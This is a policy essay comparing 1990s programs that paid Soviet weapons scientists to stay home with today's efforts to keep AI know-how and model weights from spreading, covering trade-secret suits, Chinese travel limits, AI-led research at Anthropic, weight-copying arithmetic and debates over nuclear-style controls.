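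Two other co-founders of Thinking Machines, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, left OpenAI in August 2026, Zoph for Google and Metz for Meta. Researchers who change employers so frequently know the methods of several competitors. All of these moves were between American companies, and they spread know-how among developers that were already close to one another. That is a much smaller danger than Danilenko's years in Iran.

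### Trade-secret suits

California courts do not enforce agreements that bar an employee from joining a competitor. Many AI companies have turned to trade-secret suits instead, according to lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI in September 2025. Sakshi Post's *Musk's xAI alleges theft of trade secrets in lawsuit against OpenAI* summarizes the complaint, which accused OpenAI of hiring xAI's staff to obtain its source code and its methods for getting data centers running. Eight engineers and executives had allegedly left for OpenAI that summer, and xAI said that two of them had taken source code and other confidential material.

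Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI in February 2026 but let xAI try again. Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI* explains that California rejects the "inevitable disclosure" doctrine, under which a court may assume that an employee in a similar new job will use the old employer's secrets. xAI had to show that OpenAI itself had acquired, disclosed or used xAI's secrets.

By June, xAI's case against OpenAI rested on one recruiting presentation, in which the engineer Xuechen Li had allegedly shown OpenAI staff a slide marked "confidential" about xAI's reinforcement learning and post-training methods for Grok 4. Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* reports that the judge found xAI had not shown that OpenAI's engineers knew they were seeing xAI's trade secrets. The judge also found that even if Li did disclose them, OpenAI had only listened, and the law requires active conduct. The judge dismissed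 the case for good on 15 June, and OpenAI then asked for more than a million dollars in legal fees.

Under this ruling, a job candidate who volunteers a secret risks being sued, but the company does not become liable merely by hearing it. A company could therefore learn from competitors by interviewing their staff and asking careful questions, although asking outright for a secret could count as active conduct.

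If xAI had reached trial, it would have had to prove that OpenAI used the methods. In older software cases, plaintiffs could show copying by finding the original's odd mistakes in the copied program. Mondaq's *The Black Box Problem In AI Trade Secret Litigation* points out that a finished model offers no such evidence, because even its builders cannot trace its behavior to particular training choices. A training method leaves nothing in the weights like the marker that identified the source of the tularemia strain stolen in 1984.

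Apple's suit against OpenAI, filed in July 2026, rests on more tangible evidence. Apple alleges that a departing electrical engineer kept a company laptop, used a software flaw to get back into its network and downloaded confidential files. Downloads leave a record, but a researcher can remember which 3 of 20 experiments worked without leaving one, and California law lets him take a job where he will need that knowledge.

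### Travel limits in China

In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that Chinese agencies had begun to require some AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before traveling abroad. The Straits Times ran the story as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials choose people by how important they judge them to be to the country, not by rank or employer alone. Beijing had long limited travel by nuclear scientists and executives at state firms, but extending the limits to private companies was new.

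In late September, Bloomberg reported that the rule had been extended to the spouses and children of some executives at AI and chip companies, even for short trips. Both reports rely on unnamed sources. The ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer Bloomberg's questions in May, and nobody has published the list or its length.

Other evidence makes the reports more believable. On 15 September China announced new exit bans on people it considers a danger to its industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). It had also reportedly barred two co-founders of the AI company Manus from leaving while it investigated Meta's $2 billion purchase of the company. Beijing later ordered Meta to undo the deal.

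Several Chinese developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, publish their model weights, so anyone abroad can download them. The travel limits make it harder for foreign companies to hire the people who know how to build the next model. They would do less to stop a researcher from advising a foreign company by e-mail from home.

### Paying people to stay or forbidding them to leave

In the 1990s, foreign governments paid Russian weapons scientists to stay, while Russian police stopped the Miass engineers at the airport. The main difference is that the police took away the engineers' freedom to leave, and the payments did not.

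| Method | What the person can still do | What it costs the person |
|---|---|---|
| Grant from the Moscow center | Refuse it, keep the old job or look for another | Reports every quarter and visits from project managers |
| Russian police stop at the airport, 1992 | Return to the design bureau | An offer of $1,500 to $4,000 a month and, for one group, two months in a rest house |
| Trade-secret suit in California | Work for a competitor | Legal costs, and damages if the court finds against him |
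| Exit approval in China | Travel when officials agree | Foreign jobs, conferences and, for some, family trips |

Grants that persuade researchers to stay become more expensive as foreign offers rise. A travel ban costs a government about the same to enforce whether the offer is $4,000 a month or $4 million a year, and the researcher loses the extra pay. High pay abroad therefore makes a ban more tempting for governments.

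The harm to the government from restricting AI experts' travel comes later and is harder to measure. The Straits Times notes that engineers with ambitions abroad may have to choose early in their careers between leaving and staying for good, and that Chinese companies may find it harder to recruit. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia, says in Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* that China had done very well at bringing its specialists home, but that these may now be "one way journeys". That possibility gives Chinese researchers abroad a reason not to return.

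### Could grants work here?

The Moscow center's $280 a month per person was a large sum compared with a $100 salary. OpenAI's reported average pay is $1.5 million a year, or $125,000 a month, and $280 is about 0.2 percent of the monthly figure. Paying 1,000 people that average for one year would cost $1.5 billion, about as much as the Moscow center has spent on more than 85,000 people since its founding.

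It is also unclear who should receive the money. Current staff at the leading developers know the most, but their employers already pay them more than any grant program has offered. Young researchers who cannot get such jobs would welcome a grant, but they have little know-how to protect. GAO raised the same objection to paying the youngest people on the Energy Department's projects. Other researchers leave for reasons of conscience, including one who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because he feared that the company and its competitors were racing to build something they might be unable to control. A grant could support someone like him in safety research at a university, but he had already decided to leave, so it would do little to change where his know-how ended up.

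Outside funders paid Russian scientists in the 1990s because the Russian state had stopped paying them properly. AI companies today can outbid governments, and the American government has little reason to pay people to leave American firms. A foundation might do so if it wanted to slow AI development or move people into safety work, but it would have to compete with offers like Meta's for the people it most wanted.

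Grants to keep AI researchers at their employers would be easier to test than the grants to Soviet weapons scientists. Sales of weapons secrets were rare and hidden, while AI researchers change employers often and usually in public. If one in five would otherwise move within a year and grants halved that share, a study could detect the difference with about 200 researchers who received grants and 200 who didn't. It would only measure moves, so it would miss researchers who stayed but described their work to friends at other companies.

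Grants would make more sense if AI researchers' pay collapsed. A crash in AI investment could leave thousands of experienced researchers with few job offers, much like the Soviet warhead designers in 1992. Pay could also fall if AI systems took over much of the work.

### When models do the research

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, with no human involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL4, where the AI "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, and reached AL5 in none of the work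 measured.

Anthropic's own models made these ratings. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and Slack messages and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the rating. Two Claude models may make the same mistakes, so the second is a weak check on the first.

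The scale also makes the jump look sharper. More than 90 percent of the work was already at AL3 or higher, and at AL3 AI does large parts of a task under close direction. A modest improvement could move many tasks to AL4 at once.

*How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributes most of the current speed-up to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 if it includes other developers' models. Staff thought the strongest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Either they overestimate the help they get, or something else, such as computing power, limits how much that help improves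 the models.

Researchers outside the companies found a clear limit to what AI agents can do in research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 on the research questions of two papers submitted to a leading conference but not yet published. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for using the model and separate credits for renting chips. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would, on a scale of 1 to 6. One got a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

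The agents did all the engineering without help. They fixed broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments, which most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had not expected. But they were bad at judging what was worth pursuing. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after 5. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the approach. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways on one of the questions.

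Two papers are a small sample, and the graders, who had answered the same questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written them. Newer models may do better. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of AI development depends on open questions like these. Much of it consists of raising a known score, which agents already do well, so Anthropic's 26 percent and the two rejections can both be right.

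If both are right, builders' engineering know-how is already being written into files, while the judgment about what to try stays mostly with people. Anthropic's hiring fits this. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* reports that managers now put autonomy and judgment ahead of specific technical expertise, and that juniors fell from 27 to 9 percent of technical hires. Total technical hiring still grew. If developers train fewer juniors alongside experienced colleagues, fewer people will acquire that judgment, and competitors will bid even more for those who have it.

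AI agents can also log every experiment they run, including failures that a human researcher might remember but never write down. Like drawings, these logs can be used by many people at once, and a departing employee or an intruder could copy in minutes what a colleague would once have needed years in the laboratory to learn.

A developer could also train its next model on such logs, and the weights would then contain some of the know-how they now lack. A stolen copy of a model that could do its developer's research would help a thief with enough chips build that model's successor.

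## How far the comparison between scientists and model weights holds

Paying weapons scientists to stay made sense only if five things were roughly true. There had to be few enough of them to pay, and governments had to be able to find them. A scientist with a decent income at home had to be willing to turn down a foreign offer. If he sold his knowledge anyway, the sale had to take long enough for someone to notice. The last condition was that one sale would not lead to many others, since if it did, preventing most sales would achieve little.

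Ronald Lehman, who chaired the Moscow center's board, stated the premise about offers in ISTC's *Annual Report 2003*. He wrote that scientists who had "a worthy standard of living" and did research they had conceived themselves could turn away recruiters from hostile states, terrorist networks and the black market. The other premises are implicit in how the center worked, because it could run a payroll only if the scientists were limited in number and it could find them.

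### Five premises and four carriers

The table applies the premises to a weapons scientist, a foreign student the scientist teaches, a closed model that its developer hosts, and a weight file that anyone can download.

| Premise | Weapons scientist | Foreign student | Closed model on a hosted service | Published weight file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The carriers are few | Yes, tens of thousands | At first, but every class adds more | Yes, the developer and the companies that house its machines | No, anyone can become one |
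| Governments can find them | Most of them, through their institutes | While they are enrolled | Yes | No |
| They respond to offers | Many do | Seldom, if their own government sent them | The developer does, but an employee who leaks out of conviction does not | Some might, but nobody can check that they deleted the file |
| A transfer is slow and visible | Emigration is, but advice and copied papers often are not | Yes, it takes years | Collecting answers takes weeks and leaves records, but copying the weights takes hours | No |
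| One transfer does not cause many more | Mostly true | No, students can teach | True of a single answer, false of the weights | No |

Even the scientists fit these premises only loosely. The Moscow center had supported about 74,000 people at more than 900 institutions since 1994, according to the National Research Council's *The Unique U.S.-Russian Relationship in Biological Science and Biotechnology* (2013). The center could find them because, unlike Danilenko, the diamond specialist who went to Iran, they still worked at known institutes.

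Transfers of weapons expertise were not always easy to see. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, argue that nuclear controls suit AI badly, partly because a country that helps another build a bomb has to move reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists across borders, which others notice relatively easily. That is true of reactors, and it was true of the Miass engineers, whom police stopped in groups at an airport. But Danilenko began working in Iran in about 1996, and the IAEA did not describe his role in public until 2011. In how easily others notice the transfer, a consultant is closer to a copied file than Klyman and Piliero suggest. The main difference is that no other buyer could use the hours he spent working for Iran.

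Higher pay also deters only people who are motivated by money. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about employees of AI companies who might release model weights because they believe everyone should have them. They also describe a researcher at an American company who visits a rival country, where officials press him to reveal research ideas before he can leave. A higher salary would not prevent either leak, and it would not have stopped Klaus Fuchs, who spied out of political conviction.

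A closed model on a hosted service fits the premises better than the scientists did. Its developer is a company with an address, investors who want income and a government that can send it a letter, as the Commerce Department did to Anthropic in June 2026. Rivals can still distill the model, but this takes a great many exchanges and leaves records, so the developer can see the leak and slow it down. If a rival then publishes the student model it trained on those answers, anyone can copy it.

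A published weight file fails all five tests. Paying a developer could therefore work before it releases its weights, but not after others have copied them, because one holder's refusal to share would not keep the weights from anyone.

### What $39 million bought in 2002

According to its *2002 Annual Report*, the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) paid 25,857 people $39,018,234 that year for 1,691,672 days of work. On average, each person received $1,509 for 65 days, or about $23 a day. In 2003 the average was $1,695 for 72 days.

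In 2002 the center paid for the equivalent of 7,690 people working full time, at about $5,100 each, counting 220 days as a full working year. Nearly a third of the people it paid worked on its projects for 25 days or less, and about three-quarters for no more than 100. Only 1,062 worked more than 200 days. No weapons program could use the days the center paid for, but those days made up less than a third of the average recipient's working year.

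A model with 1.05 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1.05 trillion bytes, or 8.4 trillion bits. A connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) a second can send it in 8,400 seconds, or 2 hours and 20 minutes. In the 65 days that an average scientist spent on his project, the same connection could send 668 copies.

The recipients can send copies too. If everyone who has the file sends it to one new person in each round, there are 1,024 copies after ten rounds, which take less than a day. If a scientist trains 20 students in five years, and each of them trains 20 more in the next five, his knowledge has reached 420 people after ten years, most of whom know less than he did.

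However, each running copy of this model needs at least 14 Nvidia H100 chips just to hold its weights, so running all 1,024 at once would take more than 14,000 chips. Someone who has the file but no chips, and no money to rent them, can't run the model.

Payments also achieve less when the thing being protected can be copied. Suppose 1,000 people each hold something that a hostile buyer wants, each has a 1 in 100 chance of selling it, and a grant halves that chance. If they are weapons scientists with different skills, the expected number of sales falls from 10 to 5, and the grants prevent about half the harm. If they all hold the same weight file, a single sale is enough to do the harm. The chance of at least one sale falls only from 99.996 percent to 99.3 percent, so the grants prevent almost none of it.

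The example assumes that people decide independently and that the first leak does all the damage. The second assumption is too strong, because a thief who quietly sells the weights to one buyer does less harm than one who posts them on a message board. But the buyer can post them too, and then the thief's discretion would no longer limit the harm.

Money does more if it is spent earlier, while the file is still in one place. A developer can limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold its weights. At 10 megabits a second, a hundredth of the speed above, the theft would take almost ten days, giving security staff that long to notice. The limit would bring back some of the slowness that border guards relied on in 1992, but it would not stop an employee from carrying the file out on a disk.

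### Skills fade and files do not

A weapons scientist loses value even if nobody intervenes, because he forgets procedures he no longer practices, retires, and eventually dies. By 2006 the US Energy Department's count of dangerous Soviet specialists had shrunk by about two-fifths, although some of the people no longer counted had moved to other work.

Grants slowed this decline a little, because some of the center's projects kept scientists working close to their old specialty. The governments had to accept this to reach the scientists at all, and they could accept it because the risk shrank with time. A program that kept the scientists from taking their skills elsewhere for one working lifetime would have achieved most of its purpose.

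The weights in a file do not change, so a copy made today will give the same quality of answers in 2050, if someone still has software that can run it. In some ways it will be more useful, because cheaper chips will make it cheaper to run. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise say that people could go on exploiting published instructions for a biological weapon indefinitely.

Newer models overtake older weights, which is the closest a file comes to aging. How much this reduces the danger depends on the use. A two-year-old model becomes less useful for breaking into computers as defenders find and fix the flaws it can exploit. But a pathogen will be no harder to grow in 2030 than in 2026, so a model that could guide a beginner through the work in 2026 could still do so in 2030.

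Control over a closed model is most useful in the months before an open model can do the same things. Epoch AI and others measure that lag at less than a year. The Moscow center could take two years to open and still find most of its scientists at their institutes, but a program for model weights that took two years to start would miss several generations of models.

### What each instrument would have to reach

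#### Salary

The nearest equivalent of a salary would be paying a developer not to publish its weights, or to publish them later. Every developer whose model is close enough to the best to matter would have to be paid, since one publication would make the others' restraint pointless. There are far fewer such companies than there were weapons scientists, but each would ask for much more than $1,509, because a large training run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and a company that gives its model away usually expects something in return, such as customers or reputation.

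A worse difficulty is that if governments paid companies not to publish dangerous models, some companies would have a reason to build one and announce plans to publish it, and new AI developers can start up at any time. Paying Soviet weapons scientists could not create many more of them, because the Soviet Union ended in 1991, although GAO found that some young people had joined the payroll.

Governments could pay for security instead, as the Cooperative Threat Reduction program mostly did. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the program, which helped secure enriched uranium and chemical weapons, as a precedent for securing AI chips, but they do not mention salaries. A small developer with valuable weights and a poor security team may be the closest thing today to a Russian institute with uranium and a broken fence, and helping it would create less incentive to make threats.

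Hendrycks and colleagues think such security could stop terrorist groups and disloyal employees, but not the best-equipped states. Closing every route open to those states could take years. They say more than a tenth of researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and that removing them would send that talent abroad.

#### Screening

The center screened applicants to find those with weapons experience, because someone without it had nothing dangerous to sell. A company that hosts a model screens customers to exclude some of them, based on what they intend to do with the answers. Soviet career records could at least suggest who had worked on a warhead, but no record shows what a new customer intends.

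Hendrycks and colleagues suggest identity checks like those in biotechnology, where a laboratory has to justify its need for hazardous materials. A virologist at a known institute could use a model with fewer restrictions once the developer had verified her, while a new anonymous account would face all the restrictions. The developer could cancel her access if she tried to get around the remaining safeguards. These checks would have to cover every customer, including the services that resell access, and Anthropic's trouble with resellers suggests this is the hard part. The checks would not apply to anyone who runs the model on their own computer.

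#### Monitoring

Each project agreement set terms for the center's visits and audits. In 2002, the center's staff did financial audits of 248 projects, visiting 386 institutes. American defense auditors examined 36 projects, usually with technical experts. Neither group observed what scientists did when they weren't working on these projects.

The developer of a hosted model can monitor its use more easily, because every exchange passes through the developer's machines and can be recorded. Once a model's weights are published, only the chips that run them can be inspected. Hendrycks and colleagues would therefore require sellers of advanced chips to obtain a license that names the buyer, and data centers to install tamper-evident cameras. They also propose chips that estimate their own location from signal delays, to within tens or hundreds of kilometers, which is usually enough to identify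 the country. A chip could also be designed to stop working unless it regularly receives a new electronic authorization.

They admit that none of this is foolproof. Covering most chips would also take years, since the features would spread as owners replaced old hardware. The features would show where a chip is but not what it is doing, so someone who legally owns 14 chips in an approved country could run any published model on them without being flagged.

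#### Ending support

The last instrument was to stop paying. In July 2008 the center's board approved money for its first pilot plan to make an institute financially self-sustaining, according to a cable from the US Embassy in Moscow, *ISTC Governing Board Meeting in Moscow* (2008). This came 14 years after the first grants, although the State Department had already started to wean some institutes off its own funding. About two years later Russia announced that it was leaving the center.

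The center's other route to independence was partners, outside organizations that commissioned research. Partners supplied 48 percent of new project money in 2002, 41 percent in 2003 and about 42 percent in 2005, so institutes as a group did not appear to be moving toward supporting themselves through partners in those years.

A developer could support itself if it earned enough from hosted access to have its own reasons to keep its weights closed. The leading American companies already do, and need no subsidy. The developers that trail them have the most reason to publish their weights, since a free model is one of the few ways to win users from a stronger paid one. A program would have to support those companies until their paid services earned enough to sustain them. Many of them are Chinese, and it is hard to imagine Congress paying Alibaba to keep a model's weights closed.

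The center also had the consent of the scientists' own governments, which no grant could buy. The payments were possible only because Russia gave that consent for years. Haidar (2026), in *Kazakhstan’s Nuclear Legacy Offers Lessons in Age of AI and Geopolitical Rivalry*, reports on a September discussion among Kazakh and American officials who took part in the threat reduction of the 1990s. Conditions for cooperation were unusually favorable then, and major powers are now competing militarily again. A plan to pay Chinese developers, or to track chips in China, would need the same kind of consent from a government that is richer than Russia was and has less reason to give it.

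### The argument over non-proliferation as a model

People disagree about whether governments should borrow from nuclear policy at all. Hendrycks and colleagues say they should. Their strongest reason is that, although ideas and weights are easy to copy, developers also need enormous numbers of advanced chips, which are physical objects that few companies can make. The researchers report a correlation of more than 95 percent between the computing power used to train a model and its results on standard tests. If computing power matters that much, governments can limit what terrorists and small hostile states build by treating chips somewhat like enriched uranium.

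Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, reject the nuclear comparison. Their best argument is that an export cartel works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them. Uranium and plutonium met this condition because they are scarce and few countries could produce them in the form a bomb needs. Chips are the closest equivalent in AI, but Horowitz and Kahn think they fall short. Smugglers have already moved large numbers of them to China, the few firms that dominate the supply chain will not dominate it forever, and better algorithms reduce how many chips a developer needs.

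The two sides partly agree. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls give the controlling country time before others catch up, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that non-proliferation is not a permanent solution and only gives governments time to prepare. They disagree about how long that time lasts and whether it justifies the downsides of the controls. Smuggling alone does not settle this, because imperfect controls can still slow people down.

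Horowitz and Kahn have the stronger argument about model weights. The correlation that Hendrycks and colleagues report is about training, and running a finished model takes far fewer chips. Limits on chips can affect who builds the next model, but they do little to restrict who uses a model whose weights are already public. Even for training, computing power predicts capability less reliably than the correlation implies when the models are close together, as Grok 4 and GPT-5 were.

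Horowitz and Kahn also say that nuclear weapons are unusual because even the oldest and crudest one transforms a state's position, while a somewhat better AI model is only somewhat more useful. That holds for most state uses of AI, but it is less convincing for a terrorist who wants one particular ability, because a model either can or cannot get him past the step where he would otherwise fail. For this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

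In June 2025 Horowitz and Kahn thought it was still uncertain whether AI would really help unskilled people make such weapons. A year later, Herzog, Berke and colleagues noted in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (2026) that several leading developers had added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make chemical or biological weapons. This is weak evidence that the models do help novices, but it shows that the developers, who have a commercial reason to play down the danger, no longer treat it as merely hypothetical.

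Horowitz and Kahn also argue that more physics PhDs make it easier for a country to build weapons of mass destruction, yet nobody regulates degrees the way governments regulate weapons. The Soviet case partly contradicts them, since Russia closed a university program for Iranian students in 1998. But Iran could look for courses elsewhere, so such a ban can do little.

Horowitz and Kahn recommend bodies like the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which set standards for technology many people already have, rather than an agency modeled on the nuclear inspectors. This suits hosted models well but published ones only until release, because a regulator cannot recall a file the way it can get a dangerous drug off pharmacy shelves. A drug regulator also does its most important work before anyone sells the drug. If Horowitz and Kahn mean to include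 that part, their proposal is stricter than it first sounds.

Klyman and Piliero make a similar diagnosis and propose limiting what states do with AI. They point to the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property through hacking, and to the American-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which restricted how ships behaved without limiting the ships themselves. Such agreements survive when the technology changes, but they bind only governments, and the person most likely to misuse a published file may not be under a government's control. To address that problem, Klyman and Piliero separately propose that governments require companies to carry out rigorous risk assessments in secure facilities before deploying an advanced model.

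Herzog and colleagues also concentrate on the time before release. Their strongest reason is that a developer usually learns first that its model can do something new, but it takes weapons experts to judge whether the new ability is dangerous. They want a standing forum where the two groups decide together which abilities need closer scrutiny or limits. In April 2026 more than 100 experts met at Asilomar in California to start such a forum, and the organizers then published seven principles. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) states that developers should assess a model's abilities before releasing it and support stronger oversight as the risks grow.

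In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue for early restraint because arms control treaties worked on things that states could define, count and inspect, while AI will often matter through the systems it changes. Once a developer has released an ability, or a military or laboratory has come to depend on it, there is much less room for restraint. This fits the comparison with weapons scientists closely, because a model resembles a scientist under contract only before anyone else has the weights.

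Nobody has to follow the principles, which the conference secretariat adopted on its own authority. Several leading AI companies and some states have endorsed the idea of continued meetings, but that does not commit them to withhold a profitable model. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that companies have often stopped short of restraint when it would affect their own valuable products. The center in Moscow at least had contracts, audits and money it could withhold.

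Others, such as Dodge and Hochberg (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, think any such restraint would be a mistake. They point out that AI can greatly increase a state's power, which is why the United States and China are investing so heavily in it, and argue that a state that limits itself risks falling behind one that does not. This is a serious objection to limits on how capable AI may become. It is a much weaker objection to checking whether a model can help a stranger grow anthrax before publishing its weights, because neither the United States nor China gains power when a terrorist group gets that help.

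One of the Asilomar principles comes closer to the old payment programs than anything else in this debate. It says governments and companies should pair limits on access to dangerous abilities with efforts to reduce the incentives that drive states and others to seek them. The Moscow center worked on the incentives of sellers. Once anyone can copy a model's weights, there may be no seller left to persuade, which would leave only the incentives of the people who would use them. Diplomacy has traditionally dealt with states' incentives, but it is in poor shape. Shaw and his co-authors report that negotiators at the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took every mention of AI out of the draft and still failed to agree on a final document.
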